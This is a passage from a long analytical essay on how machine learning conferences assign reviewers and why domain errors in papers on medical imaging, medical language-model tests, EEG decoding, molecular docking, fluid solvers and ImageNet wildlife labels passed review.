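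Most of what such a rule needs already exists. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* that organisers could apply the reward for geographic variety to areas of expertise. The program would then add a bonus, λ, for each distinct area among a paper's reviewers. The sepsis paper would score 1.55 + λ with A and B, and 1.25 + 2λ with A and the physician, so the physician would get the place once λ exceeded 0.30. If λ exceeded 0.65, the program would assign the physician to the speech paper as well, so the bonus would have to be modest or apply only to application papers.

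The same paper proposes a stricter option for conferences that want an experienced reviewer on every paper. The program first assigns only senior reviewers, then fills the remaining places with junior ones. Organisers could run a first round with domain reviewers in the same way. To save time, the program discards most of the weak matches before it optimises, and the physician may be among them, so organisers would have to run the domain round before that step.

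After the first phase, AAAI's organisers realised that text similarity did not fully capture a paper's subject area, so in the second phase they used 70% text similarity and 30% subject-area match. This helps only if the list of areas names the field of application. If the areas included medicine, and only the physician matched the sepsis paper's area, the physician would score 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 = 0.615, while researchers A and B would get 0.56 and 0.525. If the paper's area were "machine learning", A and B would get the extra 0.3 instead, and the physician would be further behind than with text similarity alone.

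The correction also came late for some papers, because AAAI could reject a paper after the first phase if its reviews were overwhelmingly negative. The second sepsis team's paper, whose 0.70 looks poor beside a published 0.89, could have been rejected before AAAI used subject area to choose its reviewers.

Measures against collusion can affect small fields more than large ones. In a letter about its 2027 conference, AAAI (2026) announced that its assignment algorithm would not let two people review each other's papers if both had bid to do so. The algorithm would also heavily penalise such reciprocal pairs when they arise without bids, although AAAI acknowledges that narrow domain expertise can produce them naturally. If only two people at the conference understand intensive-care records and both have submitted papers, each is the obvious reviewer for the other. The penalty makes the algorithm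 more likely to choose somebody who knows less about intensive care.

### Who is in the pool

Ji, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Scholarly Data Taxonomy Management*, point out that even a perfect optimiser cannot make up for a reviewer pool that lacks expertise. Their point is about expertise in general, but it applies to fields of application too, since no algorithm can assign a physician if the pool has none. They add that organisers usually fill gaps through personal networks and ad hoc searches, which favours the organisers' own communities. They propose software that searches a database of 240,000 researchers.

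Conferences recruit many of their reviewers from their authors. At ICML 2026, each submission had to name one of its authors as a reviewer unless it was exempt, and people with four or more submissions generally had to review. These rules could bring in physicians who co-write application papers. But ICML also required reviewers to have research experience equivalent to that of a second-year graduate student in machine learning or a related field, and to be a primary author of at least two peer-reviewed papers in a related venue.

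ICML named 15 such venues as examples. They cover machine learning, computer vision, language processing and the mathematics of data, and none is a medical, legal or chemistry journal. The list was not meant to be complete, and the organisers reserved the right to relax the criteria. Still, an intensive-care specialist with fifty papers in clinical journals and none in machine learning would probably not have qualified. The rule makes sense for finding reviewers to judge a network's design, but it excludes some of the people best able to judge the domain claims.

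Other reviewers have both kinds of training, such as physicists who later moved into machine learning. The software can recognise them only from their profiles, and NeurIPS gives conflicting instructions about what to put there. Its 2026 handbook requires profiles to be up to date "with all publications", but a question-and-answer list just below says people need not upload publications unrelated to the conference's topic areas. A physician who follows the second instruction could leave out a study of how long doctors take to record a sepsis diagnosis, which may be the best evidence for assigning them the sepsis paper. ICML similarly told reviewers to include only relevant papers.

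There is some reason to leave papers out of a reviewer's profile, since a single co-authored paper on an unfamiliar subject can raise the reviewer's ranking for that subject, as Liu and colleagues point out. But missing papers can also cause problems. Under AAAI's formula, no bid can raise a text score of zero, so a physician whose profile had nothing in common with the sepsis paper would gain nothing by bidding on it. Listing clinical publications under a separate heading, as Pan and colleagues do with applications, would keep the evidence without mixing it into the reviewer's machine learning profile.

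It is unclear how many reviewers have clinical, legal or scientific training. ICML's reviewer rules, the NeurIPS handbook and AAAI's account of its 2026 matching give no figures. Asking reviewers about their professional training when they register would provide these figures and also identify the members of D.

Venues may not need many reviewers from the field of application. NeurIPS had 21,575 submissions and 21,921 reviewers in 2025. If 5% of the submissions made important medical claims (an invented share), about 1,080 papers would each need a physician. If each physician reviewed five papers, 216 could cover them, or about 1% of the reviewer pool. In practice it would take more physicians, because their specialties would have to match the papers, and a cardiologist is not much better able than a machine learning researcher to judge a paper on skin cancer.

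## Which clinical errors have passed review?

Clinicians have found serious faults in published machine learning work on medicine, sometimes years after other researchers began to build on it. These cases show that reviewers can miss a wrong domain claim, but not how often they do, because critics tend to pick influential work that already looks suspicious. Measuring an error rate requires an audit of every paper in a defined set, and most audits so far have counted faults that people can find without medical training.

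### The labels of ChestX-ray14

In 2017, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health presented a collection of chest X-rays at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). Later that year they increased the number of labels from eight to fourteen. The resulting dataset, ChestX-ray14, contains 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, and dozens of teams have published results on it.

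A program generated the labels from the radiologists' written reports, without anyone looking at the images to label them. It searched the reports for the names of diseases and excluded those that a report ruled out. The developers told users to expect the labels to be more than 90% accurate.

The radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2021), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, describes what happened when somebody did look. Oakden-Rayner took about 50 images for each label and checked whether the finding was visible, first by a permissive standard that accepted any plausible sign and then by one closer to clinical practice. For the eight original labels, these were the shares of labelled images that showed the finding:

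| Label | Developers' estimate | Permissive standard | Clinical standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Atelectasis (airless lung tissue) | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Nodule | 96% | 76% | 64% |
| Fluid around the lung | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Mass | 75% | 64% | 46% |
| Infiltration | 74% | 66% | 36% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |

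The average falls from 87% to 73% under the permissive standard and to 57% under the clinical one. The comparison is rough because the developers calculated their figures on a different set of X-rays. With 50 images per label, a result of 70% also has a standard error of about 6 points, so the small gap for pneumonia could be due to chance. Oakden-Rayner was the only reader, worked from compressed images, and did not know which patients had a fever or other symptoms. But chance can't explain the gap for enlarged hearts, and the permissive standard counted doubtful labels as correct.

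Radiologists write reports for colleagues who already know the patient. A doctor can use a report that reads "No change compared to previous," but a program can't determine from it what is in the image. The program could therefore read every report correctly and still label many images wrongly. The developers had good evidence that their labels matched the reports, but their unstated domain claim, that a report describes everything visible in the X-ray, was wrong.

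The worst label was emphysema, which usually means a chronic lung disease. In 86% of the images with that label, the patient instead had subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The CVPR reviewers are not to blame, since the developers added emphysema and five other labels later.

This is a label error, in the terms used for the sepsis paper, and only someone who can read X-rays could find it. The usual machine learning checks would not reveal it, because a model trained on faulty labels can score well on a test set with the same faults. Still, a reviewer with no medical knowledge could have asked whether a radiologist had looked at a sample of the images.

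Labels from radiologists can mislead too. For MURA, a collection of 40,561 arm and shoulder X-rays, radiologists at Stanford marked each study as normal or abnormal during their ordinary work. Oakden-Rayner found that they had marked 92% of studies with fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. Many radiologists had apparently taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age. That reading is sensible in a clinic, but it makes the labels unreliable for a model meant to detect arthritis.

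### A collapsed-lung detector that recognised the treatment

The pneumothorax label was the most accurate of the eight original labels, but in 80% of the correctly labelled images, the patient already had a chest drain, a tube that lets out the air that has collapsed the lung. Often the lung no longer looked collapsed. Among the images without a drain, only 60% of the labels were right.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) tested a public copy of CheXNet, a well-known detector trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) it missed had no chest drain. The team then sorted the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and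 0.77 for those without.

The three figures are slightly inconsistent. If the team compared both groups with the same images of other patients, and 80% of the cases had drains, the overall figure should be about 0.91 (0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77). The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but a radiologist would expect a gap in this direction.

The detector did best on patients who already had a chest drain. They needed it least, because a pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. Like the antibiotic orders in the sepsis paper, the drain shows that a doctor has already made the diagnosis. A team that excluded treated patients could face the same problem as the second sepsis team, because an AUROC near 0.77 would look poor beside the published 0.87.

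CVPR's reviewers accepted the collection with a pneumothorax label that mostly marked patients who had already been treated. CheXNet first appeared as a preprint, so its 0.87 had not been through conference review.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification. A label covers several groups of patients that nobody has told apart, and good results on a large or easy group hide poor results on another. They also found it in a hip-fracture model that Oakden-Rayner had helped build. The model had an AUROC of 0.994 and detected 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, for which a doctor would most want a second opinion. The test set had only 38 subtle fractures, so the model missed about four.

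Software can find some of these groups. The team used a simple clustering program to sort the pneumothorax images by how the model represented them. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in a cluster with few errors, against 17% in a cluster with many. The same program found almost nothing useful in MURA. A machine learning reviewer could reasonably ask authors to run this analysis, but someone still has to recognise the drain and know that it means the patient has been treated.

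The more common check, breaking down results by age or sex, would not reveal the drains. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that such checks are limited by what the hospital has recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise notes that clinically important failures do not always follow the categories available to developers. Doctors also leave traces other than treatment in images. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, give the example of skin photographs in which dermatologists have drawn marks next to a lesion.

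### Exam questions as a measure of medical skill

Language model researchers often support medical claims with exam results. A popular test, MedQA, consists of multiple-choice questions from the US Medical Licensing Examination. Each question describes a patient and usually asks for a diagnosis or treatment, and researchers have taken high scores as evidence that a model "encodes clinical knowledge". In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years relied on tests made from medical exams.

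Alaa and colleagues then checked whether success on MedQA predicts success with real patients. The correct answer to each question was a drug or a diagnosis. They searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten notes in which a physician had written the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan", and tested the models on those cases. They also calculated

α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the MedQA question),

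which would be close to 1 if a correct exam answer guaranteed a correct decision about a similar patient.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | Accuracy on real cases | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

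For GPT-4, a correct exam answer barely helped predict the real decision, since α was 0.29 and the model's accuracy on all the real cases was 0.28. Llama 3 ranked sixth of seven models on the exam but first on the real cases. The correlation between the two rankings is about −0.04, or 0.12 without GPT-4, although seven models are too few to establish much.

Some of the fall in accuracy arises because the exam lists possible answers and real notes do not. All the models did worse on MedQA itself when the list was longer. GPT-4 also often gave no answer to the real cases. Two patients who get the same drug may have little else in common, so a real case could be much harder than the exam question it was matched to. Alaa and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, and its models are now old. But a newer model's higher exam score would not answer the objection, which is about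 what the exam measures.

Using an exam as a substitute for clinical practice is an error of construct validity. Anyone could suspect the problem, but testing for it required patient records and medical coding systems, and physicians would have to decide which real cases are comparable to an exam question. The survey of cited papers was not limited to machine learning conferences, so those conferences are not solely responsible for this practice.

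ICML itself published this criticism as a position paper. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also presented hidden stratification at a machine learning venue, the 2020 Conference on Health, Inference, and Learning. Reviewers at such venues can evidently follow a domain argument when it is written out and supported with numbers, which is easier than noticing unprompted what a paper omits. It probably also helped that a radiologist and a machine learning researcher each did an estimated 40% of the work on hidden stratification.

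Interest in construct validity extends beyond medicine. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles about language-model tests from leading machine learning and language-processing conferences and offers a checklist for people who design new tests.

### Correct answers without the image

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler experiment, removing the images from medical questions associated with the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA ones. A paper that reported the 86.6% as skill at reading medical images would claim far more than the test supports.

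This does not mean the model cheated. A doctor can often make a diagnosis from a good description, and it is no fault in a model to do the same. Gu and colleagues therefore had clinicians help to identify 175 NEJM questions that nobody should be able to answer from the text alone. Each had five options, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. GPT-5 gave these results:

| Version of the 175 questions | With image | Without image |
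|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options in a different order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All four wrong options replaced with unrelated ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

GPT-5 still did much better than chance without the image, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which scored about the same. GPT-5's advantage over chance disappeared when the researchers replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. This suggests that it relied on familiar combinations of options, on how common each diagnosis is, or on questions it had seen in training. Reordering gives weaker evidence, since the fall from 37.7% to 32.0% amounts to ten questions. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer, as a careful doctor arguably would.

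In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read, so shortcuts may not explain the whole drop.

Gu and colleagues criticise widely used tests rather than particular conference papers, and later models may do better. Their work is most useful here as an example of how reviewers could divide the labour. Any machine learning reviewer, even one with no medical knowledge, could ask authors to repeat an experiment without the images. But a clinician must decide which questions require the image, because the result is hard to interpret otherwise.

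### What the audits counted

The broadest audit of conference papers concerns reproducibility, meaning whether other people could obtain the same results. McDermott, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducibility in machine learning for health research*, read 511 papers that machine learning conferences had published between 2017 and 2019 and compared health papers with those from other areas:

| Share of papers that | Health | Computer vision | Language processing |
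|---|---|---|---|
| used public data | about 55% | over 90% | over 90% |
| released their code | about 21% | about 39% | about 48% |
| used more than one dataset | about 23% | about 80% | about 58% |
| reported how much results varied | about 44% | about 21% | about 32% |

Health papers did worse on the first three measures and better on the last. Privacy law and patient consent explain much of the shortage of public data. These measures are not error rates, since a paper without public code can still be correct. But about four in five of these health papers had no public code, which gives reviewers less chance of finding general errors.

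The low number of datasets also matters for domain claims. Hospitals differ in whom they test, how they treat patients and what they record, so a model that works at one hospital may fail at another. Reviewers who aren't physicians can still ask for a second hospital's data, but a physician is more likely to know which differences would matter.

Papers can be hard to check even when they use the same public records. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* describes a review of 28 studies that used one intensive-care database to predict deaths. When the reviewers followed the published rules for choosing patients, more than half the time their sample size differed from the reported one by over 25%. The second sepsis team's result depended on excluding the right patients, so the team would have had to describe its rules much better than these studies did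 for others to check it.

Readers can detect some false results from the reported numbers alone. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) describes a program that checks whether any set of correct and incorrect predictions could have produced a paper's scores. For example, a model cannot detect 93% of 20 sick patients, because 18 patients would be 90% and 19 would be 95%. The program checks several scores together and allows for rounding.

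Fazekas and Kovács had earlier applied this idea to 100 papers on finding blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The useful part of each photograph is a disc, and the black border around it makes up about 30% of the pixels. Some authors counted the border, which a program almost always classifies correctly, and others did not. A program that classified 94% of the pixels inside the disc correctly would score 95.8% with the border included (0.7 × 94% + 0.3 × 100%). About 30% of the scores in the 100 papers fitted neither way of counting. The rest fitted one or the other, and the papers' rankings compared scores calculated in different ways.

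They also confirmed an older finding by other researchers, who had traced near-perfect predictions of premature birth in 11 papers to leakage. The papers' authors had most likely generated artificial examples of premature births before separating training from test data. One of the papers reported scores that were impossible with the 38 premature births in the real data but possible with the 244 its authors had after adding artificial ones.

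The errors in the retina and premature-birth papers are general rather than clinical, and a program found them without any medical knowledge. Much of what Varoquaux and Cheplygina criticise is also general. They studied eight medical-imaging competitions on the website Kaggle, each of which scored entries on two test sets. In five, the typical difference between an entry's two scores was larger than the winner's lead over an entry at the edge of the top 10%. When scores vary this much, a small improvement on the best published score may not show that a method is better.

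More medical expertise would not necessarily fix this. MICCAI, a conference on medical imaging and computer-assisted treatment, published 221 papers in 2023 on outlining structures in images. *Confidence intervals uncovered* reports that more than half did not assess how much their methods' performance varied, and only one gave a confidence interval.

*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined published models that predict what will happen to patients during their current hospital stay. It found that 40.2% used diagnosis codes as inputs, although hospitals finalise those codes only after the patient has left. Spotting this fault requires knowledge of hospitals. The team also trained its own models to predict deaths from such codes. These models were very accurate, and the codes that contributed most included "brain death" and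 "encounter for palliative care".

Anybody would be suspicious of "brain death" as an early warning, but most of the other codes look like facts a doctor would know on the first day. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* explains that the codes usually have no time stamp that would show otherwise, so a machine learning reviewer could easily let them through even after checking the dates of all the other inputs. The 40.2% covers published models in general, not just conference papers, and includes every model that used the codes, whether or not it would have failed without them. The share with a serious error may therefore be lower.

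None of these audits had clinicians check the domain claims in a random sample of papers accepted at machine learning conferences. That would be expensive, but software could do part of the work. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations. A language model checked all 1,047 answers in the test set, and three physicians then recalculated 50 of them without seeing the disputed values. The team chose the 50 on which the original and new answers differed most, which helps find errors but gives a poor estimate of how common they are. To estimate the error rate, the physicians would also have to check a random sample of answers, including some that the software had passed.

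## Which scientific errors have passed review?

Wrong domain claims have also got past reviewers in neuroscience, chemistry, physics and ecology. In each field, other researchers later documented the error in detail, so we can ask how a reviewer could have found it. A reader with the right training can see some errors in the manuscript, but finding others requires collecting new data or rerunning the experiment, which few reviewers can do in four weeks.

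### Recognising pictures from brain recordings

Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification*, reported that a neural network could tell which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The network was right about 83% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. The best earlier result the team cited was 29% for 12 kinds of object. CVPR, the conference that published the chest X-ray collection, accepted the paper.

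Spampinato and colleagues showed each of six people 2,000 photographs, 50 of each kind of object, for half a second per photograph. They showed all 50 photographs of one object in a row and paused for ten seconds before the next object, so each object had its own 25-second block. They used 80% of the photographs for training, 10% for choosing the network and 10% for testing. They put all six people's recordings for a photograph in the same set, a precaution that a careful machine learning reviewer would look for.

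EEG signals drift because changes in the skin and in a person's general state slowly shift the voltage, whatever the person is looking at. Every recording from the dog block therefore shared a background that the piano block did not have. If the team split the pictures at random, about 96% of the test recordings came directly before or after a training recording of the same object (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). The network could classify the object by detecting when the recording was made.

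Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, tested this explanation by repeating the experiment with one person, once in blocks and once with the pictures in random order. They analysed the recordings with and without a filter that removes slow changes. These are the results for three of their five programs:

| Program | Blocks, no filter | Random order, no filter | Blocks, filter | Random order, filter |
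|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, as in the 2017 paper | 63.1% | 0.7% | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Support vector machine, a simpler method | 100.0% | 2.7% | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| Convolutional network | 85.9% | 2.1% | 60.5% | 2.1% |

With the pictures in random order, no program did clearly better than guessing. Li and colleagues then gave the random-order recordings false labels, assigning the same label to every recording in a block regardless of the picture. Without the filter, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The programs could identify the block even when its pictures had nothing in common. On the original team's data, the 2017 network was still right 92.9% of the time when given only one millisecond of each recording, which is too short to show how a brain responds to a picture.

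The original team replied in Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020), *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, conceding that drift had inflated the 83%. With properly filtered data, the 2017 network reached 21.8% and a newer one 48.8%, which they still consider a real result. They also tested their networks on recordings of the blank screen between blocks. A network that relied on drift should have named the object shown just before or after, but accuracy was 4% to 9%, compared with 5% for guessing. They attributed Li and colleagues' results to inattention, because the sessions ran for more than 23 minutes without a break.

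Palazzo and colleagues' best evidence is the blank-screen test. However, they also ran a random-order experiment, in sessions half as long, and their networks did no better than guessing either (2.1% to 3.0%). On the same recordings, the best network identified the block 19.6% of the time. The remaining 48.8% therefore depends entirely on blocked recordings, and Li and colleagues' 60.5% shows that a filter can leave traces of the block. Some of the 48.8% may reflect what people saw, but neither team could recognise the objects once the order was random.

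This is data leakage, and its source was visible in the manuscript, where a table of experimental settings lists the order of the pictures as "Sequential". An EEG researcher would probably have objected to combining that order with the random split, while a machine learning reviewer might not have known that EEG signals drift. But the manuscript also stated that the team had filtered out everything below 14 cycles per second, which would have reassured an expert about drift. The team later told Li and colleagues that this was a misprint, which no reviewer could have discovered by reading the manuscript.

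The inflated 83% also set an unfair standard for later work. A team that showed its pictures in random order and recognised 10% of them would have scored four times chance, but its result would have looked hopeless by comparison.

### Drug molecules in impossible shapes

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein. Docking programs predict the molecule's pose, meaning its position and shape once it is bound. Researchers usually score a pose by its root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) from the one found by experiment:

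RMSD = √((1/N) Σᵢ dᵢ²)

Here N is the number of non-hydrogen atoms, and dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of atom i. By convention, a prediction succeeds if its RMSD is at most 2 ångströms (Å), a little more than the length of a typical bond between two carbon atoms.

A predicted pose can have a low RMSD and still be physically impossible. Each atom may be close to its true position while a bond is far too long, a flat ring is bent, or part of the molecule overlaps with the protein. Older docking programs such as AutoDock Vina and Gold have built-in rules against most of these faults.

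*PoseBusters* (Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane, 2023) examined five neural-network docking methods, four of which had been published at machine learning conferences: EquiBind (ICML 2022), TankBind (NeurIPS 2022), and DiffDock and Uni-Mol (both ICLR 2023). Their developers claimed that all five methods outperformed standard programs, but they used only RMSD to judge the poses and did not check whether they were physically plausible.

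Buttenschoen and colleagues wrote software that rejects a molecule's pose in a protein if, for example, a bond length is more than 25% outside its normal limits, an atom in a flat ring lies more than 0.25 Å out of the plane, or at least 7.5% of the molecule's volume overlaps with the protein. These limits are loose enough for almost all the experimentally determined structures in their tests to pass.

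They used two test sets. The Astex set has 85 well-known examples, most of which the neural networks had seen in training. The new PoseBusters set has 308 examples that none of them had seen. The table combines the results in *PoseBusters* with two RMSD figures from *TEMPL*, a later comparison of docking methods:

| Method | Astex: within 2 Å | Astex: also plausible | New set: within 2 Å | New set: also plausible |
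|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDock | 72% | 47% | 38% | 12% |
| AutoDock Vina | 58% | 56% | 60% | 58% |

Gold's results were close to Vina's, with 64% of its poses both accurate and plausible on the Astex set and 55% on the new one.

DiffDock's fall from 72% to 38% reflects a general problem, since any machine learning reviewer could ask how a model performs on examples unlike its training data. The further fall to 12% reflects the domain error, because about two-thirds of the poses that counted as successes on the new set were physically implausible.

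The comparison was somewhat unfair to DiffDock, which had to search the whole protein, while Vina and Gold searched only a region around the correct site. That could explain some of the difference in RMSD, but it doesn't explain the bent rings. When Buttenschoen and colleagues adjusted the finished poses with physics software, many became plausible, though DiffDock still did worse than the older programs.

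Reviewers could see that the manuscripts contained no plausibility check, and a structural chemist would have known to ask for one. Reviewers had no way to tell how many poses would fail such a check, but the developers could have found out by checking predictions they already had.

Neural networks have since overtaken the older programs on several tests. *SigmaDock* (Prat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) produced predictions that were both accurate and plausible for 79.9% of the PoseBusters set, compared with 12.7% to 32.8% for other recent neural-network methods. It was the first such method to beat classical docking after training only on the older data. It was given the pocket's location and did not have to predict the protein's shape. Two of its developers had also worked on PoseBusters.

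Newer "co-folding" models such as AlphaFold3 predict the structures of the protein and the molecule together. In *ProtGlycanDock* (2026), a test on sugars, DiffDock produced more plausible poses than Vina, and most co-folding models did better than both. *PoseX* (2025) found that AI methods beat physics-based ones at fitting molecules into protein structures determined with a different molecule bound. But in two examples that *PoseX* examined closely, every co-folding model except Boltz-1x produced the mirror image of part of the molecule, which can change how a drug acts.

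Accuracy and plausibility still do not always improve together. The method in *Group Ligands Docking to Protein Pockets* (2025) beat DiffDock on RMSD but produced fewer plausible poses. *CORAL* (2026), designed mainly for the protein clumps called amyloid fibrils, predicted poses within 2 Å for 48.7% of 130 general targets, but for only 35.1% when the pose also had to be plausible. Both papers reported these failures, which the 2022 and 2023 papers had not done. *EasyDock 1.3*, a program that automates docking, now includes the PoseBusters checks.

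Knowing which predictions to trust is now a bigger problem. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) took 25 predictions per target from seven co-folding models. When a model produced both right and wrong poses for a target, the pose with the highest confidence score was right 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for a pose chosen at random. A reviewer of a docking paper in 2026 would therefore need to ask about confidence scores as well as bond lengths.

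### Slow competitors in fluid dynamics

Engineers simulate the flow of air and water by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as speed and pressure vary in space and time. Standard solvers divide space into cells and time into steps. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer to compute. Many machine learning researchers train neural networks to produce an approximate answer faster.

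How impressive a speed-up is depends on the baseline, the solver that the network is compared with. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) say that a comparison is fair only if the network and the solver have either equal accuracy or equal running time, and the solver is efficient for the equation being solved.

Suppose a solver uses a very fine two-dimensional grid to produce training data, and a network learns to imitate it with some error. Halving the grid's resolution leaves a quarter of the cells and often allows time steps twice as long, so the solver does an eighth of the work. Halving it three times makes the solver 512 times faster. If the coarse-grid solver is still as accurate as the network, a network that is 500 times faster than the fine-grid solver has no advantage, and it is unfair to compare its speed with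 the fine-grid solver's.

McGreivy and Hakim searched for every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a standard solver's. They excluded one popular type of network already known to be slower. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed to beat the standard solver. Among those, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, 14 used a fair one, and two were doubtful. When McGreivy and Hakim were unsure whether an article met a condition, they assumed that it did.

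McGreivy and Hakim also reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver was faster in seven. Lu and colleagues' network went from 24 times faster than the baseline to 10 times slower, and Kochkov and colleagues' went from up to 80 times faster to slightly slower. The method in the most cited article, by a different Li and colleagues, was still faster, but its advantage fell from 1,000 times to 7. The reruns mostly covered highly cited articles on simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. The 79% is not an error rate for conferences, because the sample also includes journal articles.

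A weak baseline is an error in what a method is compared against, and some weak baselines take more expertise to spot than others. By McGreivy and Hakim's ratings, at least 41 of the 60 articles with weak baselines compared speeds at unequal accuracy. A machine learning reviewer who knows that solvers can trade accuracy for speed could notice this in the manuscript. Another 18 had weak baselines only because the solver was inefficient, which usually takes a specialist to recognise. Some of these were still easy to spot, since three articles reported a weaker baseline in the abstract than in the results or appendix, and one used a two-dimensional program for a one-dimensional problem.

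McGreivy and Hakim partly blame weak baselines on a lack of domain expertise among machine learning researchers, but add that even people who have developed solvers for years find it hard to predict which will be fastest on a given equation. A specialist reviewer might therefore suspect that a baseline is weak without being able to prove it.

Articles with fair baselines tended to report smaller improvements, which put them at a disadvantage with any reviewer who compared headline figures. McGreivy and Hakim also looked at 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, and none reported only negative results. They recommend that reviewers reject papers for unfair comparisons, but not for failing to beat the baseline. The second sepsis team would also benefit from this rule.

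### Wildlife labels in ImageNet

Reviewers often ask authors to use ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Its most popular version has 1,000 classes, 269 of which are wild animals. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) paid 20 wildlife specialists to check all 13,450 wildlife images in the validation set, which researchers use to score their models.

The specialists found that 12.3% of the images had the wrong label. Among broad animal groups, the rate ranged from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles, but in five individual classes it was at least 90%. Nearly all the "black-footed ferrets", an endangered species, were pet ferrets photographed indoors. Most of the "kit foxes" were young foxes of other species, because "kit" is also a word for a young fox. About half of the "leaf beetles" were other beetles sitting on leaves.

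These mistakes come from how ImageNet's developers collected the pictures. They searched for each name on Google Images and asked members of the public to confirm the results, without consulting wildlife experts. Someone who doesn't know that a kit fox is a species will confirm a picture of a fox cub as a kit fox.

The class names contained errors too. The developers intended the classes not to overlap, but 11.9% of the wildlife classes did. For example, ImageNet has one class for mongooses and another for meerkats, which are mongooses. A biologist could have found the overlaps just by reading the list of names. The specialists also found 11.5% of the classes unclear.

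How much these errors matter depends on what a paper claims. Wild animals make up 27% of the validation set, so wrong wildlife labels affect about 3.3% of its images. That may be tolerable in a general test of object recognition, although researchers often claim a new record by a smaller margin. The same error rate would be serious for a paper claiming that its model could identify species, because the model would be marked wrong for correctly recognising an egret labelled "crane".

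The errors in the 1,000-class version of ImageNet have passed through thousands of reviews in which reviewers accepted ImageNet scores or asked for them. The reviewers who accepted the original ImageNet at CVPR in 2009 did not approve this list of classes, because the 1,000-class version followed a year later for a competition.

### What a reviewer could have found by reading

| Case | Type of error | Visible in the manuscript or class list | Needed new data or a rerun |
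|---|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings | Data leakage | One block per object, with test pictures from the same blocks as training pictures | Effect of random order; the missing filter |
| Docking | Unsuitable metric | No check of physical plausibility | Share of implausible poses |
| Fluid equations | Unsuitable comparator | Speeds compared at unequal accuracy | Speed of the best available solver |
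| ImageNet wildlife | Wrong labels | Overlapping class names; labelling by non-experts | Share of wrong images |

In every case, a domain reviewer could have found a reason for doubt, but not the size of the error. A reason for doubt is often enough, because the reviewer can ask the authors to measure the error. ICML's two-week response period is long enough to check a docking method's existing predictions or rerun a fluid paper's solver on a coarser grid. Spampinato and colleagues could have trained their network on five people and tested it on the sixth. When Li and colleagues did this with the original data, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. The test is imperfect, because brain signals differ between people, but it would have given reviewers reason to question the reported accuracy before publication.

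A biologist could have found the problem by checking a small random sample of the wildlife images. Luccioni and Rolnick spent nearly $10,000 to have all 13,450 checked. With an error rate of 12.3%, a random sample of 20 images has a 93% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.877²⁰). A sample of 100 would contain about 12, enough to show that the problem was common.

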